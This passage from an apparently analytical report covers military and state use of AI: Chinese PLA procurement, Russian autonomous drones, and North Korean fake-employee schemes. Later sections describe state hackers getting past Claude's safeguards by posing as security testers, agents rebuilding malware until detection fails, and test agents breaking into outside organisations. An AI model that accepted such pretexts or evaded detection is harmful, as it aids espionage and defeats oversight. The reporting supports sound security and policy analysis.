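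An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That average is far below the ceilings on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies, but it leaves out secret contracts, which may well be the largest.

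The military's AI-related purchases appear to be growing. A 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found only 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020, but the two studies sampled different records, so their totals can't be compared to measure growth. "AI-related" is also a broad label, which in the 2025 study covers virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and factory robots as well as language models.

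### What a purchase notice proves

A public request shows that a unit wanted a product, and an award shows that a supplier won the contract. Neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that anyone in a headquarters now relies on it. Probasco and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether the PLA adopted what companies proposed. Most of the requests they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that buyers were experimenting and expected many of the projects to fail.

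The wording of the requests can also mislead. In those about space, the Chinese term for "target" may mean something to shoot at or just an object for a sensor to detect. Some of these requests mention an "algorithm" that could be AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and Probasco and colleagues counted those requests anyway. Other researchers will struggle to check such choices. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually because they are so sensitive.

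Neither study includes classified purchases, and a military would presumably classify its most important projects. The notices may therefore miss some of the AI the PLA has, while also exaggerating how much of it works. They are most useful for showing which jobs ordinary units think are worth trying to give to a model. By 2026, those jobs included work on a command system and training for cyber attack.

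### How the state reaches private laboratories

The PLA can use an open-weight model without its developer's permission. A unit can download Qwen or DeepSeek, install it on an isolated network and retrain it there, and the developer may never find out. A military notice that names DeepSeek is therefore not evidence that the company agreed to anything. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to negotiate terms with its suppliers.

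When the military wants a company's help, it can offer contracts. Hu Jintao introduced the policy of military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defence plans. It is meant to let the armed forces use civilian technology and to make the old state arms companies compete. Officials have used the phrase less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals. Even small public contracts attract companies because they can lead to more profitable private ones, and registered military suppliers also receive subsidies.

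The results so far are mixed. Of the 15 organisations that won the most AI-related awards, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two awards were firms that report no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state companies or the research institutions, and two-thirds of the firms were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues relied on what each firm says about itself, and they think many almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

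Civilian universities also work on military AI. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. Its tasks included tracking fast-moving targets with layers of AI models and designing underwater drones quickly.

The committees' report also says that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been customers with technical questions, since at least one military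 office wanted to run Zhipu's models, or they could have been asking for something that Zhipu does not sell to the public.

The state could also compel companies to cooperate. Moolenaar says that Chinese AI companies are "beholden to Chinese law" and could hand customers' data to the government on request. That matters most when the developer runs the model on its own servers. A customer that downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere need not send its queries to the developer.

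### Commanders, purges and data

If a PLA headquarters did adopt such a system, official writing suggests that a human commander should still make the final decisions. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. He selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control, and searched their full text for combinations of phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or about three a week.

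The number of articles insisting on human authority rose mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Its AI-related articles increased from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share insisting on human authority grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles connecting AI with command grew nearly as fast, roughly tripling. The figures therefore support Lim's more modest conclusion that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the older message about human authority.

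The *PLA Daily* argues on professional grounds that a machine can sort data and draft options, but only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. One 2018 article calls the human the "leading factor" in war, however far AI advances. Commanders may let machines act within limits as long as humans can still step in. Lim cautions that nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so it shows the institution's public commitments but not what officers believe or how they would behave under pressure. His method also counts phrases and does not interpret each article closely.

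But the PLA is losing the experienced commanders on whom this promise depends. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and he made his career in party discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. At the July session where he asked for an intelligent military system, Xi also called for a deeper fight against corruption in the forces and said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

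Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both happened because Xi does not fully trust his officers. In this account, he removes some of them and hopes machines will make up for the rest. Probasco and colleagues independently support part of this account, reporting that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But the military was buying AI well before the latest purges, so the purges cannot explain why it started, though they may explain why Xi is willing to leave senior posts empty.

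Lim also argues that purges corrupt the data that military AI needs, and fabricated data is one of the themes he searched for in the newspaper. An officer who fears an investigation has good reason to report that an exercise went well and that every vehicle is ready. A model that learns from such reports, or summarises them for a general, will repeat their false claims. The problem should be worst for general-purpose models in headquarters, because they work largely from documents that people write. A program that recognises submarines from sonar recordings depends much less on honest reporting. Nobody outside the PLA has measured how much of its data is false, and Xi's demand for rigorous testing may be partly an attempt to find out.

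### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although American politicians often assume that it is racing to build AGI. The three writers are arguing against an American race, so they too have a position to defend, but Chinese leaders' public statements mostly support them.

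The clearest statement of China's approach to AI is Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, at its first study session on AI since 2018. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) calls for self-reliance and a strategy "strongly oriented toward applications". The official Chinese text, reproduced in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, lists China's strengths as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. These strengths would help China more in spreading AI widely than in a contest to build one superior system. Xi also admitted to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies.

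The same speech also plainly shows a wish to lead. Xi said that China must make breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to seize the initiative and win an advantage, and he wanted the country to concentrate its forces on advanced chips and basic software. Chinese military writers have had similar hopes for years. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022, found that they saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, though many feared that the PLA was behind. But China could hope to overtake the United States through thousands of useful applications without expecting AGI to do it in one step.

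Policy since then has favoured applications. The government's "AI Plus" initiative aims to spread the use of AI throughout the economy, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers have adopted it, though this official figure may count firms that barely use it. The PLA's small, fast purchases fit the same pattern. The committees' description of Beijing's aims abroad as "global market share and long-term dependence", quoted in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, fits too. Letting companies publish their models' weights is a sensible way to win customers, but a government that thought those companies were close to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow it.

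Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of technology. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, a January 2026 speech on the industries of the future, Xi (2026) told officials to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to prepare for technology running out of control. He wanted new industries to be both free to develop and well managed. He was speaking about emerging technologies in general, and his warning does not commit Beijing to slowing down. Still, it suggests that if an American official raised the danger of uncontrollable AI, Chinese leaders would already be familiar with the idea.

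The main weakness in the case that China is not racing to build AGI is that it may be unable to. In its November 2026 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that American export controls have left China well short of computing power and that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). A government short of computing power would probably emphasise cheap models and practical uses whether or not it wanted AGI. China could also have a secret programme, which purchase notices would be unlikely to reveal.

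On balance, the public evidence suggests that Beijing's present policy is to spread existing AI through the economy and the armed forces while trying to close the gap in chips and basic research. It is much less certain that Beijing would keep to this policy if it had more computing power. If chips became plentiful, a government that preferred applications would use most of them to run models in factories, ministries and military headquarters. A government that had been waiting for the chance to pursue general AI would concentrate them in one or two laboratories for very large training runs, and would probably stop those laboratories from publishing the results.

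## What can Russia and North Korea do without frontier models of their own?

Russia and North Korea both benefit from AI, although neither has a model that ranks among the world's best or is likely to build one soon. Russia puts small, specialised programs into cheap drones and adapts general-purpose models that foreign companies have published. North Korea claims to have AI-guided attack drones, which outsiders have not confirmed, and earns money with the help of American chatbots. The evidence on Russian drones is fairly good because Ukrainian engineers take apart the ones that come down. Most of what is known about North Korea's weapons comes from its state media.

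### Putin's forecast and Russia's means

Vladimir Putin said at an open lesson in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026). He revised this view on 26 November 2026, telling a conference held by the state-owned bank Sber that owning the latest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority", according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). A country must also reorganise its management, factories and public services around the technology, he said. Mitre similarly told the US Senate that adopting an invention well has mattered more than inventing it. But the argument also suits a country that cannot afford to build the most advanced models. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread*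 (2026) reports that Putin complained in the same speech that such models cost more and more and that investors might never recover their money.

Russia's data centres can draw about 1.8 gigawatts of electricity, against 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*, which relays the Moscow Times. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so they give only a rough idea of the gap in AI. The Russian government's AI strategy sets a modest target of raising national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. If capacity is measured as in the supercomputer rankings, a single American machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, passed that mark in 2022.

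Ukraine has since destroyed part of Russia's computing capacity. In October 2026 its drones hit three data centres of the technology company Yandex, one of Sber's and one serving the social network VKontakte. The Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, including the most powerful, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. The Yandex and Sber sites together held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!* cites a Russian newspaper's estimate that full repairs will take up to six months, while the internet activist Mikhail Klimarev doubts that Yandex can finish them in a year, or at all. Yandex has restored most of its cloud services by moving them to other sites. Replacing the Nvidia A100 chips in its supercomputers will be harder, because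 sanctions bar their sale to Russia.

Data-centre construction was already slowing before the strikes. TechCentral.ie reports that the volume under way fell by more than 41 percent between May 2023 and May 2026. The Moscow region was expected to gain 66 megawatts of capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199, partly because the local electricity grid is close to its limit.

Russia is also short of money and skilled people. Its AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The state wants universities to graduate 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, but many experienced engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine and new graduates could follow them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies with Russian roots, such as the cloud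 provider Nebius, clearly prefer to invest in countries where institutions restrain the government.

Russia's models lag behind the leading ones. In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare answers. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing the New York Times, reports that Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in November 2026 that the new version of its GigaChat model was approaching leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek, though he was presenting his own product. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* reports that the Kremlin has conceded that Russia cannot compete with the leading American language models, but still counts Russia among five countries in the race.

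### Foreign models on Russian servers

Russia gets around this weakness by using foreign models. Bondar's CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) finds that Russian developers seldom train large models from scratch. They instead adapt open-weight models for government and military use, either Western ones such as Llama and Mistral or Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Companies also adapt such models on their own servers, according to *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* by the Czech broadcaster ČT24. It also reports a claim, based on public debate and leaks, that even GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alisa were trained partly with Western and Chinese models.

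In November 2025 Putin insisted that defence and the security services use only AI developed in Russia. He had earlier called for "protected" domestic AI in automated command systems, and that December he told his defence minister, Andrei Belousov, to report on further ways to develop AI for defence, according to the Russian technology site CNews. In February 2026 he set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include Belousov and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. These are all statements of intent. Bondar's finding about military applications is better evidence, but it concerns what developers designed the software to do and does not establish that a Russian headquarters has planned an operation with it.

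A borrowed model gives Russia only some of the independence Putin wants. Once Russia has downloaded a model, a foreign supplier can't shut it off, which is one of his fears. But downloading does little about his fears that a model trained on foreign values will pass them on to millions of users, or that a program will secretly serve someone else. Retraining can change a model's answers about politics, but the people doing it may not find everything its first developer trained into it. Russia would also fall further behind if foreign companies stopped publishing good models. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Moscow's pursuit of independence has so far shifted its dependence from America towards China, and Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* reports unease in Russia about relying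 too heavily on Beijing.

Propaganda is the best-documented use of general-purpose models on Russia's behalf. In September 2025 Recorded Future, an American company that tracks cyber threats, reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, was probably running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3 instead of paying a Western company for access. If so, a supplier could not cut the network off by closing its account.

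*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a fake news site in a Russian-backed campaign, before and after it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The model helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read them in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The experiment did not measure how many people the site persuaded in real life, and much propaganda of this kind reaches few readers.

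### Finishing an attack after the radio link fails

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from it. Jamming is most dangerous near the target, where defenders have placed their equipment and the drone is flying low. If the link breaks in the last few seconds, an ordinary drone usually misses.

Onboard vision takes over for those seconds. Bondar describes how it works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software on the drone then tracks the object from frame to frame and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone carries on without the pilot. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, because it follows whatever moves and stands out from the background. A person has chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if a civilian steps into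 view.

Ukraine has similar equipment. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes the TFL-1, which also continues to the target by itself after a person has picked it. All these systems use narrow AI, and their programs are tiny compared with language models.

The scale is new. Volunteers designed the Molniya attack drone in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it had proved effective at the front. The first version reportedly cost about $300, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. According to Bondar, every Molniya version now in mass production has basic AI functions as standard.

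Manufacturers have often claimed more than the evidence supports. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and a Lancet operator told a Russian interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of the sea-drone attack thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way. Kronshtadt had promised since 2021 that its large Orion drone would become steadily more autonomous and that its drones would fight in coordinated swarms. Wrecked Orions lacked the kind of onboard computer that this would normally require, and Ukrainian soldiers did not report any such swarms to CSIS. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

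| Drone | Best available evidence | Who chooses the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orion | Wreckage without advanced onboard computing | A person |
| Lancet | Operator's account of AI help at the end of an attack; footage that suggests human control in one case | A person |
| Molniya | Reports of image tracking in mass-produced versions | A person, before the link fails |
| V2U | Wreckage with an AI computer and no radio link; Ukrainian reports of its behaviour | Probably the drone |

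### The V2U

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is the most relevant to the question of autonomy. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which would have let an operator communicate with the drone. Those recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they did carry a small Nvidia computer capable of running image-recognition software.

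Without a modem, nobody could steer the drone after launch, but this alone does not prove that it chose what to attack, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no link either. Bondar's evidence that the drone chose its own targets comes from Ukrainian analysis of the onboard software and from battlefield reports. The drones were seen searching for and selecting targets, and they flew in groups with painted markings that apparently helped them recognise one another. She concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. That degree of confidence seems right, because most of the evidence comes from one side in the war, though anyone with access to the wreckage could check the hardware claims.

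Bondar also reports that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. She gives no error rate, and nobody outside Russia can calculate one. Even the Russians may not know it, because a drone without a communications link cannot send back a picture of what it hit.

None of this requires a general-purpose model. The V2U reportedly uses a freely available type of image-recognition program, trained to pick out certain objects. Like other narrow AI, it cannot judge context, such as whether the people beside a vehicle are surrendering. Russia also still depends on foreign suppliers for hardware. Bondar identified 705 parts relevant to AI in recovered Russian drones, of which more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9 percent from companies headquartered in China. The parts are mostly ordinary commercial electronics, which governments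 find much harder to keep out of Russia than the large chips used to train frontier models.

### What North Korea claims and what outsiders can confirm

Most of what is known about North Korea's programme comes from KCNA, the state news agency. Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024. In March 2025 he watched a test of drones with AI, and the published photographs show hits on ground targets, including a tank (Topky.sk, *Severokórejský vodca dohliadal na test výkonnosti samovražedných dronov s umelou inteligenciou*). That September he called AI a top priority in modernising weapons. TRT World's *Kim oversees North Korea attack drone test, pushes AI advancement* describes another test, after which he told officials to speed up work on AI and expand production. On 30 October 2026 KCNA reported that he had demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology at an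 exhibition (*Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets*, 2026).

The photographs are evidence that North Korea has drones that can hit a stationary target on a test range, but not that the drones use AI, because a drone with a human pilot would look the same. According to Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026), some of the small drones at the October exhibition appeared to use fibre-optic cable, an idea from the war in Ukraine. The cable carries the pilot's commands and resists jamming, so these drones have less need for AI in their final approach.

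The newspaper also doubts that North Korea can mass-produce advanced drones, because it lacks high-performance chips and must smuggle in electronics or get them from Russia and China. This is a good reason to doubt that it can mass-produce the large stealth drone on display, but a weaker one for the small drones, since Russia's cheap drones use commercial parts. North Korea could probably copy the Molniya's image tracking if Russia shared the software, but there is no public evidence that Russia has done so.

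South Korean intelligence says that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia since October 2024, and that they have gained experience of drones, electronic warfare and combined operations. North Korea's apparent fibre-optic drones suggest that its weapons designers have learned from some of that experience.

North Korean scientists' publications give a better idea of their skills. Hyuk Kim, writing for the specialist site 38 North in January 2024, found work on machine learning for pandemic control, war games and nuclear reactor safety. Some of the researchers had worked with colleagues in China. In October 2025 South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported that researchers in the North had used an Nvidia gaming graphics card. Such a card can train a program to recognise vehicles, but it is far too weak to train a frontier model. The papers show that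 the researchers are competent but have little computing power, though secret military projects may have better equipment. A 2022 North Korean law calls for automatic nuclear retaliation if an enemy attacks the leadership, but no public evidence connects that order to AI.

### Chatbots, false employees and theft

North Korea's best-documented use of general-purpose models is to earn foreign currency. For years it has placed programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and most of their pay goes to the state. United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that the scheme brought in $250 million to $600 million a year.

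The scheme used to depend on people with good technical training and passable English, both scarce in North Korea. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work after large American technology companies hired them. Some apparently could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without the model. Google reported in January 2025 that North Koreans had used Gemini to draft job applications and to research pay and vacancies. These uses are confirmed, because each company could see what its own customers typed. But neither company knows how many North Koreans it missed or how many use other companies' models, so their reports cannot be used to estimate how much of the scheme's income depends on AI.

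The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from a single attack on the exchange Bybit. Google found that North Korean hacking groups had asked Gemini about cryptocurrency and the South Korean armed forces, and had sought help with several stages of their operations. The South Korean security company Genians reported that a North Korean group had used ChatGPT to help forge a military identity card for a deceptive email.

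North Korean hackers were already stealing hundreds of millions of dollars a year before chatbots became widely available, and no public account of the Bybit theft indicates that it required a model, so it would be wrong to credit AI with the $2 billion. In these cases the models saved labour, mostly by improving language, false documents and routine code. That matters to a poor country under sanctions, because a chatbot subscription costs far less than training a programmer for years.

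### Do small models matter more than large ones?

Russia's drones seem to support the argument in *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) that American policy wrongly assumes an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Gupta and Reddie think the most important military uses of AI are specialised programs that recognise targets, combine sensor data or guide a weapon, and that a weaker country can build these without a frontier model. They point out that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on computers about 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's top chips.

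Their reasoning is based on exchange ratios, which compare the value of what a weapon destroys with the cost of destroying it. The average cost of one success is the drone's price divided by its chance of success, and the exchange ratio is the target's value divided by that cost. The table below assumes the target is a vehicle worth $2 million. The first and last prices are those that Bondar reports for the early Molniya and the Lancet. The chances of success and the $100 for onboard vision are invented for the example.

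| Weapon | Price | Chance of destroying the vehicle | Average cost per vehicle | Exchange ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap drone, jammed | $300 | 1 in 20 | $6,000 | 333 to 1 |
| Cheap drone with onboard vision | $400 | 1 in 4 | $1,600 | 1,250 to 1 |
| Lancet | $50,000 | 4 in 5 | $62,500 | 32 to 1 |

On these assumptions, a $100 addition makes each dollar spent on cheap drones almost four times as destructive. The cheap drone also beats the Lancet by a wide margin, although it fails three times out of four. A very large language model would not help in the last seconds of an attack, and it could not run on the drone's small computer.

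But the example also shows that AI is not the main reason cheap drones are effective, since the ratio is 333 to 1 even without onboard vision. It also leaves out the defender's choices. Suppose an interceptor costs $2,000 and always works. The defender then spends five times as much as the attacker to shoot down a $400 drone. But because it takes four such drones on average to destroy a vehicle, the defender is spending $8,000 to save $2 million, which is still worthwhile. Cheap drones exhaust a defender only if more arrive than it can afford to shoot down or has interceptors for.

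The bigger omission is finding targets. With 1,000 of the improved drones a month, an army could destroy 250 vehicles. If its scouts and analysts find only 100, about 400 drones will be enough and the other 600 will have no targets. Better homing then adds very little, while helping analysts find another 50 vehicles would let the army destroy 50 more. Specialised image recognition can do some of this work. A general-purpose model of the kind now in Maven may do more when the clues are scattered across many documents, but nobody has published a measurement of the difference from a real war.

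Gupta and Reddie want governments to test what systems can do and base controls on the results, though they do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. Their proposal is sensible whether the dangerous system turns out to be large or small. Some of their evidence is weaker than the Ukrainian case. For example, they cite a Chinese dataset for training software to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, but a dataset is not a working weapon. Their definition of weaponisation also covers cyber attacks and the design of pathogens, where a large model's broad knowledge may matter much more than it does on a drone.

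On the front line in Ukraine, small models on cheap weapons have had more visible effect than any language model. North Korea's small military models remain unproven, but large commercial models have helped its agents get jobs they could not otherwise have done. The two cases call for different controls. Limits on training chips will not stop a drone that runs on ordinary electronics. A chatbot company can close a North Korean account once it recognises the customer, but the customer can then turn to an open-weight model.

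## How have general models been used in attacks on computer networks?

Hackers working for states have used general-purpose models to do much of the work of breaking into networks and sorting what they steal. The best-documented cases are espionage rather than sabotage. Most involve American models, partly because American companies look for misuse and publish what they find. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing also broke into outside organisations, though no one intended them to.

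### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

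People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, including for the most important decisions, such as whether to move from surveying a network to breaking in and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude ran for one to six hours while a person spent two to 20 minutes checking the results, so the human share of the time was between 1 and 14 percent.

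The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. But Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security specialists doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Such doubts are hard to settle because Anthropic's report does not explain why the company blames China or list the technical traces that other investigators would need to check its claims. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected it to say that the model had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second. The company also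 sells Claude to defenders, and the report advises them to use AI. Still, Anthropic could see the attackers' sessions directly, so the division of labour between the attackers and the model is fairly well established, but outsiders have to take the Chinese state's role on trust.

### State hackers in 2026

The next detailed state case was Russian and comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage group, GTG-20006, appears to be Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

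The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied it. Russia's cheap attack drones already use onboard vision, so this theft could help on the battlefield, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it has. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

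AI also made it easier for attackers to avoid detection. Defenders used to gain time whenever their security software began detecting a group's malicious programs, because the group had to write new ones. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for such detections and rebuild the programs until they were no longer detected. Anthropic says that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now rebuild malicious programs faster than defenders can respond.

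It is harder to tell whether GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team, worked for a state. Its members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products, and one automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. They targeted about fifty organisations and used 13 agents to regularly gather public documents about the American military and regional defence. That looks like work for a state, but when team members took direct control of an intrusion, the victims were all in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic does not say outright that the state was behind the team's work.

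Google has found similar activity among users of its Gemini models. McCann (2026), in *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant*, reports that groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini at every stage of their operations, from researching targets to working inside networks they had entered. In May Google announced the first case in which it believes someone used AI to develop code for attacking a previously unknown flaw. The developers were criminals, not a state, and their mistakes probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

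The gap between states and other attackers is narrowing. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic finds that the method it described in November 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

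Reports of misuse show what some attackers have done, but not how much a model could do by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. A model starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database and steal its contents. The attack has 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how these form nine milestones so that testers can credit partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

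| Test | Model | Completed all 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |

No model had finished the course before April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The rise from three completions to six is limited evidence that the newer version is better, because two equally good versions would show a gain at least that large almost one time in five. However, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.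 By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all 32 steps on AISI's chart, according to The Decoder.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one in some important ways. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is little defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

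A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen partly fills this gap. The models had to take full control of a defended network, and the firm scored them from the network's logs rather than the models' reports. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. The models worked without supporting software, which a real attacker would add. However, no test of this kind includes an experienced human team that notices the intruder and changes its defences in response. A foreign ministry may have such a team, but a small hospital or a food wholesaler usually doesn't. AISI's empty network is fairly realistic for them.

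### What "Critical" means for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how dangerous its models could be in cyber attacks. Under the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, essential systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

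OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

The rating is the company's judgement of its own product. A high rating brings restrictions that drive away customers, but it also advertises the model's power to governments that might buy it. The rating describes what Astra might do without its safeguards and is not evidence that anyone has used the model to attack a hardened target. Still, a rival government learns from it that one of the Pentagon's suppliers claims to own a system capable of such an attack.

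### When the attacker is a laboratory's own agent

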